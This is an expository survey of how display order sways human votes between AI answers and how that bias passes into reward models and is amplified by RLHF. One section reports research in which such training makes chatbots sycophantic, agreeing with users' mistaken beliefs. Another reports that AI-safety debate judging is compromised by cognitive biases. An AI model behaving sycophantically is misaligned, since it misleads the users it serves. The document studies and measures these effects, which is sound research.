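Requiring people to read both answers removes the effect on attention, but a visible vote count could still sway their judgment. Position could also sway it if the site sorts by votes and the order effect δ favors the answer shown first. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a worse answer on top is expected to keep its lead only if δ is larger than the gap in scores between the two answers.

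If a pair of answers gets only one vote, an early lead can't grow, because there is no later voter to influence. With three voters, the first can influence at most two others. When items are ordered by their latest vote, as in Hogg and Lerman's activity order, an item can't accumulate an advantage.

### Ranking by quality instead

In a trial-offer market, such as the Music Lab, people try an item before deciding whether to take it. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015) argue in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* that people blamed social influence for the effects of a poor choice of ranking in the Music Lab. Sorting by downloads uses the social signal twice, in the displayed count and in the order.

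They propose a "performance ranking", which arranges the songs before each visit to maximize expected downloads, based on visibility, title, download count and estimated quality. They compared it with sorting by downloads in 400 simulated runs of 20,000 visits each, with 50 songs. When titles and quality were unrelated, the performance ranking gave the best song about ten times as many downloads as the others. Under sorting by downloads, the best song did very badly in some runs, and mediocre songs became hits.

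Abeliuk and colleagues also prove that, when song qualities are known, expected downloads under their ranking never fall as the download counts build up. Showing the counts therefore beats every policy that hides them in expected total downloads. But success was more unequal than under sorting by downloads. The best song can also fail to win if its title is unattractive enough. When the researchers gave the best songs the least attractive titles, the winner was always one of the four best songs but not always the best.

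A simpler policy ranks items from best to worst, regardless of their vote counts. *Aligning Popularity and Quality in Online Cultural Markets* (Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2016) proves that the best item then eventually takes the whole market, with probability 1. In the formula for the next vote, if the better answer is on top and r = 1, its odds of getting that vote are 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.4) = 6.25 times the current ratio of votes, so any lead the worse answer has eventually disappears.

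The predictable winner can still be the weaker answer. If that answer is always on top, its odds of getting the next vote are four times the current ratio of votes, and it takes the market just as reliably. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets* notes that, at r = 1 and with a fixed order, the item with the highest product of quality and visibility wins. According to the paper's summary, the final shares for r below 1 depend only on quality, but in the paper's formula they also depend on visibility.

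### Can a site know the quality?

All of this assumes that the site can tell which item is better without relying on vote totals. In the 2015 simulations, each song started with a sample of ten listeners, and its quality was then estimated as downloads divided by plays. Dividing votes by readers works the same way in the two-answer example. With the weaker answer on top, 40 of its 100 readers voted for it, while 10 of the better answer's 20 readers did, so the estimates are 0.4 and 0.5. But with one visitor in five reading the lower answer, the site would need about 600 visitors before the difference was twice its standard error. It would also have to record who read which answer, because the vote totals alone, 40 to 10, favor the weaker one.

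Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) tested the idea with real people in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*. They recruited 1,621 unpaid participants through online ads. Each participant chose one of ten science stories, read it and decided whether to recommend it. The researchers ran four worlds for each of four designs, with about 100 people in each world.

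When the site sorted by popularity and displayed it, each of the four worlds had a different winner. In two of them, the winner was the first story that anyone recommended. When the site sorted by estimated quality and still displayed popularity, two stories of similar quality accounted for all the wins, and unpredictability was significantly lower than under sorting by popularity. Displaying popularity still concentrated success under quality sorting. The top story took 35% of recommendations on average when the site displayed popularity and 27% when it didn't.

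The comparison favors quality ranking more than it should. Abeliuk and colleagues pooled data from all the worlds to get better estimates, so at any moment every quality-ranked world had the same order, while each popularity-ranked world had its own. A shared order alone tends to make worlds agree, as Hogg and Lerman found with a fixed order. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that a real site has only one world to learn from, and that its past activity could bias the estimates.

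The estimates are also wrong if the counts change people's judgment, because a story's rate of recommendation then includes the influence of its count. Abeliuk and colleagues tested each story separately for this effect and found none. But each story had only about 40 readers per design on average, too few to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 66%, the increase Hogg and Lerman had found among workers who opened a story.

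## How much does order sway people who compare two AI answers?

People who vote on a pair of AI answers usually have both in full view and can't see anyone else's vote. Position can then affect the result only through the order effect δ. Published measurements of its size vary widely. Paid raters in one large dataset preferred the second answer by about five percentage points, while programmers working in a code editor took the first of two suggestions 86% of the time. Some other figures appear to measure position bias but don't, because of how the researchers assigned the positions.

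### What the share of first-place wins can show

Suppose a site shows every pair of answers in random order. If answer A wins 80% of votes wherever it appears, the first answer wins 80% of the time when A is first and 20% when B is first, or 50% overall. Random order therefore keeps differences in quality from moving the first answer's overall share away from 50%, though the share can still differ from 50% if voters favor whichever answer comes first.

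The share understates an order effect when one answer is much better. With a δ of 0.2, the first answer's share is 55% when the two answers are equally good, 53% when the better one would get 80% of the votes without an order effect, and 51% when it would get 95%. Opposite biases can also cancel. If δ is 0.5 for half the voters and −0.5 for the other half, the first group chooses the first of two equal answers 62% of the time and the second group does so 38% of the time. The overall share is then 50%, even though order sways every voter.

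If better answers appear more often in one position, the share of votes for that position reflects quality as well as order. In *PerSo* (2026), people and AI models chose between two persuaders. The researchers randomized the order, but the correct choice was second in most of the items that people saw. People who answered correctly would therefore pick the second persuader more often, so the researchers warn against treating the share of people who chose each position as a measure of position bias.

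Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) report in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* that people preferred the second response "almost exactly 50% of the time" across 27,734 pairs, but this figure doesn't measure position bias. The pairs come from three public datasets, Community Alignment, LMArena 100k and PRISM. To put them in a common format, Wedgwood and colleagues randomly labelled one response in each pair A and the other B after people had voted. B would therefore have won 50% of the pairs, give or take a fraction of a percentage point, even if everyone had picked the answer at the top of the screen.

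In two of the three datasets, people could compare more than two answers. Each opening prompt in Community Alignment came with four responses, according to the codebook in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), and PRISM's participants rated up to four responses on a slider, according to *PRISM-X* (2026). Response B came second only for the AI judges that Wedgwood and colleagues tested, which read the pairs in the shuffled order. The 50% figure confirms that the shuffling worked, but it doesn't measure whether order sways people.

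### A few points among paid raters

Wang and colleagues report that the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, who worked through the data company Scale AI, preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Their grades averaged out to a tie in the rest. The second response won about 53% of the roughly 7,100 pairs that weren't ties, and that gap is too large to be chance. If order alone caused it, δ would be about −0.13.

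These results combine three grades for each pair, so an individual rater's lean may be smaller. For example, if three people independently judge two equal responses and each has a 52.2% chance of picking the second, the majority picks it 53.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The response that raters read later may make a stronger impression (recency bias), or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The second explanation suggests that nobody balanced the models across the two positions. If the stronger model wins 75% of decided pairs regardless of order, putting its response second in only 57% of pairs would produce the entire gap.

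How strongly raters preferred one response gives some support to a recency effect. They judged the second response "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and the first "slightly better" in 14.8%. The second response won 56% of these slight preferences but only 52% of the stronger ones. Since raters could not declare a tie, those who couldn't decide may have chosen the response they read last. If the second response had won more often because stronger models were placed second, it should have won more of the strong preferences too.

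But before choosing between the responses, the same raters had scored each one for helpfulness from one to five, and they could give both the same score. The second response still scored higher in 39.3% of pairs, and the first in 33.9%. A habit of breaking ties in favor of the last response can't explain that gap. The gap could arise because the second responses were better or because a recency effect raised the scores themselves.

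Wang and colleagues report the average grade for each subset of HelpSteer3-Preference. A negative average means raters tended to prefer the first response. An average more than about two standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Dataset or subset | Pairs | Average response length (characters) | Average grade | Distance from zero (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 1,483 | +0.065 | 3.6 |
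| HelpSteer3-Preference, all | 40,476 | 1,695 | −0.003 | 0.3 |
| General | 18,638 | 1,734 | +0.030 | 2.0 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 1,700 | +0.023 | 0.8 |
| Code | 8,857 | 2,101 | −0.128 | 6.3 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 1,157 | +0.042 | 2.2 |

Wang and colleagues describe the position bias as low, but the overall average is almost zero because opposite biases in the subsets cancel out. The code raters leaned towards the first response, and the others leaned weakly towards the second. The average for code is about twice as far from zero as the average for HelpSteer2-Preference, in the opposite direction. Many preferences in the code subset had a strength of 2. If that was typical, the code average of −0.128 means that the first response led by about six percentage points.

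Wang and colleagues point out that uneven placement of models could also explain this lean. The 17 models differed greatly in size, and at least one, Codestral, specializes in code. If the models that were better at code appeared first slightly more often, the code subset would lean toward the first response even with unbiased raters. If order is responsible instead, there must be a reason people favor the first response on code and the second elsewhere. Length could be the reason, because the code responses were the longest and a rater who skims the second response may favor the first. A single subset is too little to test that idea.

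### Translations and paintings

Order seems to matter very little when experts have to work through everything on the screen. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to judge Japanese translations of English news, social media posts and videos. Nine AI systems and one human had each translated the same 97 passages, and up to four translations appeared side by side in shuffled order. The professionals marked the errors in each one, then scored it from 0% to 100%, and could go back and change earlier answers. The scores hardly differed by position, although the researchers had thought the first translation might get closer scrutiny than the rest.

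This is good evidence against a large order effect in that setting, but it is weaker evidence against a small one because the translators scored each version and didn't have to choose a winner. When two translations shared a screen, the two best systems averaged 86.2 and 85.4. A one-point boost from position would be hard to notice in the overall distribution of scores but enough to reverse a comparison this close. Zouhar and colleagues did find an effect of about that size from what else was on the screen. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one appeared beside it.

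*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger leans, although the items were Chinese paintings, not AI answers. Fifteen paid specialists made 45,900 side-by-side judgments of qualities such as composition and brush technique. All 15 favored painting A, choosing it in 52.8% to 70.0% of their judgments.

These shares don't establish position bias. Zhao and colleagues describe the rest periods, minimum viewing times and repeated pairs, but not how they decided which painting was A. All five specialists in a category judged the same 612 pairs, so if the better painting was A more often than B, all five would tend to choose A more often on quality alone. That could easily happen by accident. The researchers chose good, medium and poor paintings for each category, and a program that built pairs by working down a list from good to poor would usually make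 the better painting A.

### Six seconds for the first, nine for the second

The largest order effect comes from programmers voting during their own work. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. As a programmer types, it shows two code completions from different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top completion and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and either counts as a vote. A programmer who likes neither keeps typing. Over three months, 1,642 unpaid users cast 11,604 votes.

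The software randomized which model's completion came first and showed both only when both were ready, so a faster model got no head start. Users chose the first completion 86% of the time. Because the order was random, differences in quality can't explain that share, and the order effect δ must be at least about 1.8. An effect of this size overrides most differences in quality. A completion that would win 73% of votes without an order effect would win about 94% in the top position and only 31% in the bottom one.

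The keyboard shortcuts are an obvious possible cause of the bias toward the top completion. Choosing it takes one key, Tab, while choosing the bottom one takes two, and programmers also press Tab to accept suggestions in many other coding assistants. Chi and colleagues doubt that users pressed Tab by instinct, because the median time to choose the top completion was six seconds. The median for the bottom completion was nine seconds, which they interpret as a sign of more deliberation.

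They also measured how similar the two completions in each pair were. People who chose the second completion took longer when the two were more alike, as one would expect if they were looking for differences, but people who chose the first did not.

The six-second median makes it unlikely that most users pressed Tab without looking, but it is weaker evidence that they compared the two completions. A programmer could spend six seconds reading the first one, find it good enough and press Tab without reading the second. The similarity result fits this explanation well. If people who chose the first completion had been comparing it with the second, similar pairs should have slowed them down too.

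People behave this way in the cascade model from the previous section, where they move on to the next item only if they didn't choose the one before. Suppose each completion is good enough half the time, and users accept the first whenever it is good enough. If only a third of those who turn it down go on to consider the second, the first completion gets 86% of the votes.

The shortcut could still contribute, since an extra key makes the second completion slightly harder to accept. Swapping the two shortcuts for a random half of users would separate this effect from the effort of reading, which the timing data can't do.

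Copilot Arena's users also had little reason to compare carefully, because they were trying to write code and would have gained little from finding the better of two usable completions. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions and received roughly one vote for every 390.

Votes in a chat arena are more deliberate. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally shows registered users two responses side by side. Users can choose the left or right response, or call both good or both bad. The conversation continues from the winning response, which gives users some reason to choose well. Scale AI's ranking formula includes a constant term, which can absorb an average lean towards one side. The term's value could serve as an estimate of δ, but the company did not publish it.

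Scale AI reported that slower-loading responses won more often, after adjusting for length and formatting. The company suspects that users took a longer wait as a sign of more careful thinking, but acknowledges that some other difference between the responses could be responsible. Copilot Arena avoided this problem by showing both completions at once.

### What makes the effect large or small

Order can have a large effect even when people aren't using a keyboard shortcut or programming in a hurry. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested a proposed method for supervising AI, in which two sides argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. The researchers balanced the speaking order and collected 369 human judgments. The judges chose the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, so they chose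 the first speaker in about 61% of debates (δ ≈ 0.43).

In most of these debates, the researchers had tried to exploit a cognitive bias in favor of one side. In the 72 judgments without such an attempt, accuracy was 75% when the correct side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second, so the order effect was about twice as large. A debate differs from a pair of finished answers because the second speaker may respond to the first, so order can change the arguments as well as how people judge them.

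| Setting | Were positions random or balanced? | What the task required | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Arena | Yes | Accept a completion or keep typing | 86% for the first |
| Debates | Yes | Decide which side was right | About 61% for the first |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Probably not | Score both responses, choose one and give a reason | About 53% for the second |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, code | Probably not | Choose a response and give a reason | Roughly six points for the first |
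| Translations | Yes | Mark errors in every version and score each one | Almost none |

The effort of reading explains much of this pattern. The effect was largest where people could finish without looking at the second item, and very small where the task made them work through every item. The HelpSteer raters fall in between. Paid raters, like the Mechanical Turk workers in Hogg and Lerman's experiment, can have a reason to hurry, but the HelpSteer raters also had to justify each choice in writing, which is harder after reading only one response.

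An earlier experiment on how people choose among answers to a question also supports this explanation. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) reports that position bias increased with the number of answers on the screen. The researchers used mouse movements to estimate which answers people had looked at. Attention explained some of the bias, but when eight answers were visible, the bias was stronger than their model of attention predicted.

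Skipping the second answer can only favor the first, so it can't explain the lean toward the second in HelpSteer2-Preference. If that lean is an order effect at all, recency is a reasonable guess at the cause. The average δ for a group of raters could then be small because some skim the second answer while others remember it better.

Order changes the result more often when two answers are close in quality, even if closeness isn't what makes people favor a position. The HelpSteer2 gap is concentrated in slight preferences, which is at least compatible with this effect. The effect also means that two datasets with equally biased raters can have different shares of wins for the first answer if one dataset has more close pairs.

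There is much less evidence on interfaces, because none of these studies changed one feature of the interface while keeping everything else the same. Copilot Arena and HelpSteer2-Preference differ in layout and shortcuts, but also in whether people were paid, how much they had to read and why they were voting. The gap between Copilot Arena's 86% for the first answer and HelpSteer2-Preference's 53% for the second could come from any of these differences, or from several together.

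Order could sway paid raters by more or less than the five-point gap in HelpSteer2-Preference. Uneven placement of models may have caused part of the gap. But if stronger models wrote more of the first responses, that would have hidden part of a larger pull towards the second.

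## Does an order effect in the labels change what a reward model learns?

An order effect in the labels can change what a reward model learns, but how positions were assigned matters more than how strongly order sways the voters. If every answer is equally likely to come first, a reward model still learns which of two answers is better, but it underestimates the gap between them. If answers from one source usually come first, the model overrates that source, and later training can enlarge the error. Pairwise reward models can also develop a position bias even when their training data is perfectly balanced.

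### The formula with order in it

Statisticians dealt with order effects in taste tests and sports long before anyone trained a reward model. A drink may win because the taster tried it first, and a team may win because it played at home. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the standard solution, which Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977. It multiplies the strength of whichever item comes first by a constant γ:

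P(first preferred) = γπ₁ / (γπ₁ + π₂),

where π₁ and π₂ are the strengths of the first and second items. This is the earlier formula for the order effect in another form, because δ is the natural logarithm of γ. If d is the true score gap (the first answer's score minus the second's), then

P(first preferred) = σ(d + δ).

An order effect δ of 0.1 multiplies the first answer's odds of winning by about 1.1, and a δ of 1.8 multiplies them by about 6.

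### When the order is random

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by d, and each voter sees them in random order. When A comes first, it wins with probability σ(d + δ). When it comes second, it wins with probability σ(d − δ). A's average chance of winning is therefore

½[σ(d + δ) + σ(d − δ)].

A pointwise reward model never sees the order, so this average is all it can learn from. Because σ(d − δ) equals 1 − σ(δ − d), the average can also be written as

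½ + ½[σ(δ + d) − σ(δ − d)].

If d is positive, δ + d is larger than δ − d, so the bracket is positive and A wins more than half the votes. This holds for any δ, so random order preserves the ranking of the two answers.

The gap does shrink, however. Converting the average back into log-odds gives

learned gap = d − ln[(1 + e^d cosh δ) / (e^d + cosh δ)],

where cosh δ is the average of e^δ and e^(−δ). It equals 1 when there is no order effect and is larger otherwise, which makes the logarithm positive whenever d is. The table shows the result for a true gap of 1. The two middle values of δ roughly match a five-point difference between positions, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, and the lean in the debate experiment. The last one matches the 86% of votes for the first completion in Copilot Arena.

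| Order effect (δ) | A's votes when first | A's votes when second | A's votes on average | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 75.0% | 71.1% | 73.1% | 0.998 |
| 0.43 | 80.7% | 63.9% | 72.3% | 0.96 |
| 1.8 | 94.3% | 31.0% | 62.6% | 0.52 |

With random order, a lean of a few points between positions is nearly harmless. Even the lean in the debates shrinks the gap by only about 4%, but the lean in Copilot Arena halves it.

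The same shrinkage occurs in medical statistics, where it is called the non-collapsibility of the odds ratio. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) gives an example in which a treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 5 in each of two groups of patients, but by only 4.1 when the groups are pooled. Randomizing the treatment doesn't prevent the shrinkage. In preference data, the two display orders correspond to the two groups. When δ is 1.8, A's advantage multiplies its odds of being chosen by 2.7 in either order, but by only 1.7 when the orders are pooled.

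Randomizing the order turns a consistent bias toward one position into something like random mistakes. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that label errors that favor one position are equivalent to errors that favor neither, if the preferred answer is equally likely to be in either position. For a true gap of 1, an order effect of 1.8 changes the average vote as much as flipping about 23% of labels at random, while an order effect of 0.1 changes it as much as flipping about one label in a thousand.

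Reward models tolerate random mistakes in their labels fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 data with increasing amounts of random label noise. The model's accuracy on a standard benchmark fell gradually from 84%, and reached the level of guessing (53%) only when every label was random. But the mistakes do mean that more votes are needed to detect a preference. With a true gap of 1, A's expected share is two standard errors above 50% after about 15 votes if there is no order effect, and after about 59 if the order effect is 1.8.

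Whether the smaller gap matters depends on how developers use the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model needs to rank answers correctly but doesn't need to predict the exact probability of a vote. A developer who generates ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one uses only the ranking. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps, but if every gap were half as large, the developer could compensate by optimizing twice as hard. However, small gaps shrink more than large ones. At an order effect of 1.8, small gaps fall to about 49% of their true size, while a gap of 3 falls to about 66%.

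### What a single δ leaves out

These calculations use the same δ for every pair. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) criticizes earlier models for similarly assuming that the order effect is constant across player strengths. In preference data, δ probably differs between raters, tasks and interfaces.

When raters differ in position bias, their combined votes on a single pair still favor the better answer, because each rater's votes do so on average over the two orders. But the reward model can misrank answers from different pairs. Suppose A is better than C by 1, and B is better than C by 0.8. Hurried raters with a δ of 1.8 compare A with C, careful raters with a δ of 0.1 compare B with C, and nobody compares A with B. The reward model learns a gap of 0.52 between A and C and 0.80 between B and C, so it ranks B above A.

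This exact arrangement may be rare, but a milder version seems likely in any dataset that combines several sources. If raters skim long code answers and read short chat answers closely, the score gaps between code answers shrink more than those between chat answers. The reward model can still rank the answers to each prompt correctly, but its preferences about code will influence the chatbot less than they should.

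Order effects are a more serious problem if some answers gain more from coming first than others do. Butler and Whelan describe a version of the model in which each team has its own home advantage. Similarly, an answer with a strong opening might benefit more from first place than one that builds slowly. Suppose two answers would be equally popular without any order effect, but first place adds 1 to A's log-odds and only 0.2 to B's. Averaged over both orders, A wins about 59% of votes, and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.37 between them. Randomizing the order doesn't remove this gap, because the size of the advantage depends partly on the answer.

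### When one source usually comes first

Now suppose a developer compares two models, X and Y, and always shows X's answer first. X wins with probability σ(d + δ), so the learned gap is d + δ. If the answers are equally good, the reward model learns a gap of δ. This error is small when δ is 0.1. But if δ were 1.8, X would win most votes even if its answers were worse by 1, and the reward model would learn a gap of 0.8 in X's favor.

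A pointwise reward model could learn a source's position advantage from the text of its answers, even though the input contains neither the order nor the source's name. Models have recognizable habits, such as longer answers, more lists or certain stock phrases, and the reward model learns to use any feature of the text that helps predict the votes. If voters favor the first answer, and model X's answers come first and often contain lists, lists will predict winning. The reward model will then tend to score a list higher even when a different model wrote it.

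Reward models respond to the style of particular sources. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a standard leaderboard. They measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of ten language models, by comparing the answer's probability under one model with its probability under the others, and correlated this measure with the reward models' scores. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute size, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. This shows that a pointwise model can reward or penalize a source without being given the source's identity, but not that display order caused the preferences, and some styles may go with better answers.

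Partial imbalance produces a smaller error. If X's answer comes first in a share q of comparisons, two equally good answers no longer split the votes evenly. X's share is

½ + (2q − 1)(σ(δ) − ½).

If the order effect is 1.8 and X appears in the favored position 60% of the time, X wins about 57% of votes, so a reward model would learn a score gap of 0.29. The error would be much smaller for HelpSteer2-Preference. If the second position really adds 0.13, and one model's answers appear there 57% of the time, that model gains about 0.02 in score.

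Randomizing display order keeps a reward model from confusing order with source, a familiar principle from causal inference. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) discusses a similar problem in preference data that developers collect opportunistically, as users type their own questions. In its case study, the type of prompt is correlated with what the user wants from an answer, so a reward model can confuse the two. Fully randomizing the prompt type removes the confusion.

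### How much skewed data it takes

Even an error of 0.02 may matter, because reward models can learn a preference from very few examples if those examples all favour the same kind of answer. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every example that contained lists or bold text from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-labelled comparisons. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting, and labelled the formatted answer as preferred. They trained reward models on the mixture and tested them on 200 new pairs of this kind for each format. An unbiased model should choose the formatted answer about half the time.

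| Skewed pairs added | Chose the answer with a list | Chose the answer with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | Not reported |

The jump from 51.0% to 71.5% came from roughly 100 pairs at most.

A 0.7% error in a dataset may not always do this much damage. Zhang and colleagues had removed all other examples of lists, so nothing in the data contradicted the added pairs, and every added label favored the list. An order effect only tilts the votes, say 55 to 45, among pairs that also differ in many other ways. The experiment also varied the format of answers, not their order, so the step from order to style still depends on the formula above. Still, it shows that the percentage of affected pairs is a poor guide to the harm. How consistently the labels favor a feature, among the pairs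 where that feature differs, matters more.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites recent work that traces a reward model's reliance on an irrelevant feature to labels that favor the feature on average or to the feature's correlation with real quality. Always showing one source first makes the labels favor that source's features on average. Random order doesn't, unless some answers gain more than others from being shown first.

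The Zhang experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, but Fein and colleagues' results suggest that newer reward models are still sensitive to patterns like these. All five models they tested had biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and agreement with the user. The oldest favored wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to prevent this, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, apparently because they had learned a bias toward short answers from the curated data.

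### Models that read both answers

A pairwise reward model can learn position bias directly if its training data lists answers in the order voters saw them and the first answer wins more often, because favoring the first answer improves its predictions. If the dataset leaves out display order, as many do, the model can't learn the voters' position bias from it.

A pairwise reward model can still become biased toward one position. The usual test is to swap the two answers and see whether the verdict follows the answer or the position. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on several pairwise models in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. On PPE-IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions, RRM-7B was right 75.8% of the time with the answers in one order and 29.6% with every pair swapped. With a random mixture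 of orders, its accuracy was 51.0%, about the same as guessing. Testing only the better order would have made the model look reasonably good.

| Model | Task | Accuracy in the better order | Accuracy after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | Following instructions | 75.8% | 29.6% |
| Rubric-ARM | Following instructions | 71.8% | 71.0% |
| Kirin's evaluator | Predicting human votes | 94.9% | 19.2% |
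| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Judging formal proofs | 94.9% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Judging formal proofs | 85.0% | 69.7% |

Rubric-ARM is Xu and colleagues' own model, which they trained with the answers in random order. Across six benchmarks, swapping the answers changed its accuracy by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 22 points for RRM-7B. Xu and colleagues credit the random order, and they may be right, but the two models also differ in other ways, including Rubric-ARM's use of written criteria, and another model in the comparison varied by only 4.6 points. The figures for formal proofs come from *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tested language models prompted to act as judges. The problem also occurs with video. *AesRM* (2026) reports that UniRM, a pairwise reward model, reversed its verdict on 30% of pairs in one benchmark and 10% in another when the videos were swapped.

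Randomizing reply order in training doesn't always prevent position bias. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) re-examined a small evaluator that predicts human votes from a language model's internal states. Its training had swapped the two replies at random, so the labels favored neither position. An earlier version of the paper had reported 95.2% accuracy, but from a test that always put the preferred reply first. In Kirin's corrected test, accuracy was 94.9% in that order and 19.2% when the order was reversed. The evaluator favored whichever reply came first in about three quarters of pairs.

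Kirin separates the two influences with some simple arithmetic. Let s(A, B) be the model's score in favor of A when A comes first, and s(B, A) its score in favor of B when B comes first. Then

content part = ½[s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

order part = ½[s(A, B) + s(B, A)].

If the scores follow the formula at the start of this section, s(A, B) is d + δ and s(B, A) is −d + δ, so the content part is d and the order part is δ. The evaluator agreed with the human choice in 64.7% of pairs when using the content part alone. The average order part was 1.26 after the second pass through the training data and had vanished by the fourth. Accuracy on content barely changed over that period, so the bias seems to have been a temporary product of training.

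In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a pairwise reward model for creative writing, starting from written judgments by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that favored the first text about 60% of the time. To remove this bias, they kept only the 500 pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders, and they used each pair in both orders. The model trained on this balanced set still had a significant bias, but toward the second text.

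Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correct judgments, and the rate at which it chose each position moved towards 50% on average. However, it still favored the first text in some batches and the second in others. Jia and colleagues reduced these swings by giving correct judgments less weight when they favored the position the model was choosing too often in that batch.

A failed swap test is poor evidence that the human voters were biased. Kirin's evaluator and the Writing-Zero model both acquired a position bias from data in which the order of the answers did not predict the label. Passing the test does not show that the votes were unbiased either. If voters favored the first answer and one source always came first on their screens, a pairwise model trained in random order could still learn to favor that source's style. It would pass the test because it would favor the same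 answers in either order.

Pointwise models avoid the swap problem, but they can still respond to order within a text, which is a different bias. When Fein and colleagues gave five reward models multiple-choice questions, the position of the correct option affected the results for every model.

### How optimization enlarges a small tilt

A reward model's errors matter most once a developer trains a chatbot to score well on that model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that this training can turn a small bias in the reward into a large change in behavior. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but their argument applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks.

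In their model, the developer maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. The best solution has a known form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimization, with a higher β meaning a weaker penalty. Answers with higher rewards become exponentially more likely. A feature becomes more common if the answers that have it carry a higher average value of e^(βr) than the answers that lack it.

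Suppose the original chatbot uses lists in half of its answers, and answers with and without lists are equally good. Suppose also that the reward model adds a small amount t to the score of any answer with a list, perhaps because a model that often uses lists usually appeared first on voters' screens. Training then multiplies the odds of a list by e^(βt).

| Tilt in the reward (t) | Lists after training, β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
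|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 55% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 73% | Over 99.9% |

The tilt of 0.02 is the size of the error calculated above for a moderate imbalance in HelpSteer2-Preference. Zhang and colleagues started one training run with a penalty weight of 0.01, which corresponds to a β of 100. Real training usually stops well short of the theoretical optimum, so the last column is an upper limit, not a forecast.

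Several things can prevent the increase. If answers with lists are slightly worse in other ways, the reward they lose for those flaws may cancel the tilt toward lists. If the original chatbot almost never uses lists, there is little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimization, a few answers with extremely high rewards can matter more than the average and turn the increase into a decrease.

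They also connect the tilt to the votes, using the average log-odds that voters prefer the answer with the feature, taken over all pairs in which only one answer has it. If the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough of them, the reward model favors the feature on average exactly when this average is positive. When the fit is imperfect, the result still holds if the average is large enough compared with the model's errors. If one source always comes first and the answers are equally good, the average is δ. If the order is random and δ is the same for both answers, the average is zero, so training has no tilt to enlarge.

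Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, the kept reply agreed with the user more often on questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score, and less often on the others.

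Zhang and colleagues saw the same kind of growth with formatting. Their initial chatbot already tended to use lists and bold text, and training made it use them more, even with the reward model trained on none of the added pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects similar evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length skew in the preference data.

This growth resembles cumulative advantage in that a small early lead becomes a large one, but it happens after all the votes are in, so no voter is responding to earlier votes. A 52.5% lean in the data stays at 52.5% however much the chatbot changes. Early luck doesn't determine the direction either, because a source that always came first would tilt the reward model the same way every time the process was rerun.

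## How can an order effect be measured and removed?

If answers appear in random order, the order effect can be measured by counting how often voters choose the answer shown first. Removing the effect from the scores also requires a record of which answer each voter saw first. Keeping that record takes almost no work, and it halves the number of votes needed when the effect is very large. More complex methods allow the effect to differ between prompts or raters, but few human datasets have enough votes to estimate it for each rater.

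### Counting first choices

When answers appear in random order and are about equally good, δ is the log-odds of the first answer's share of the votes.

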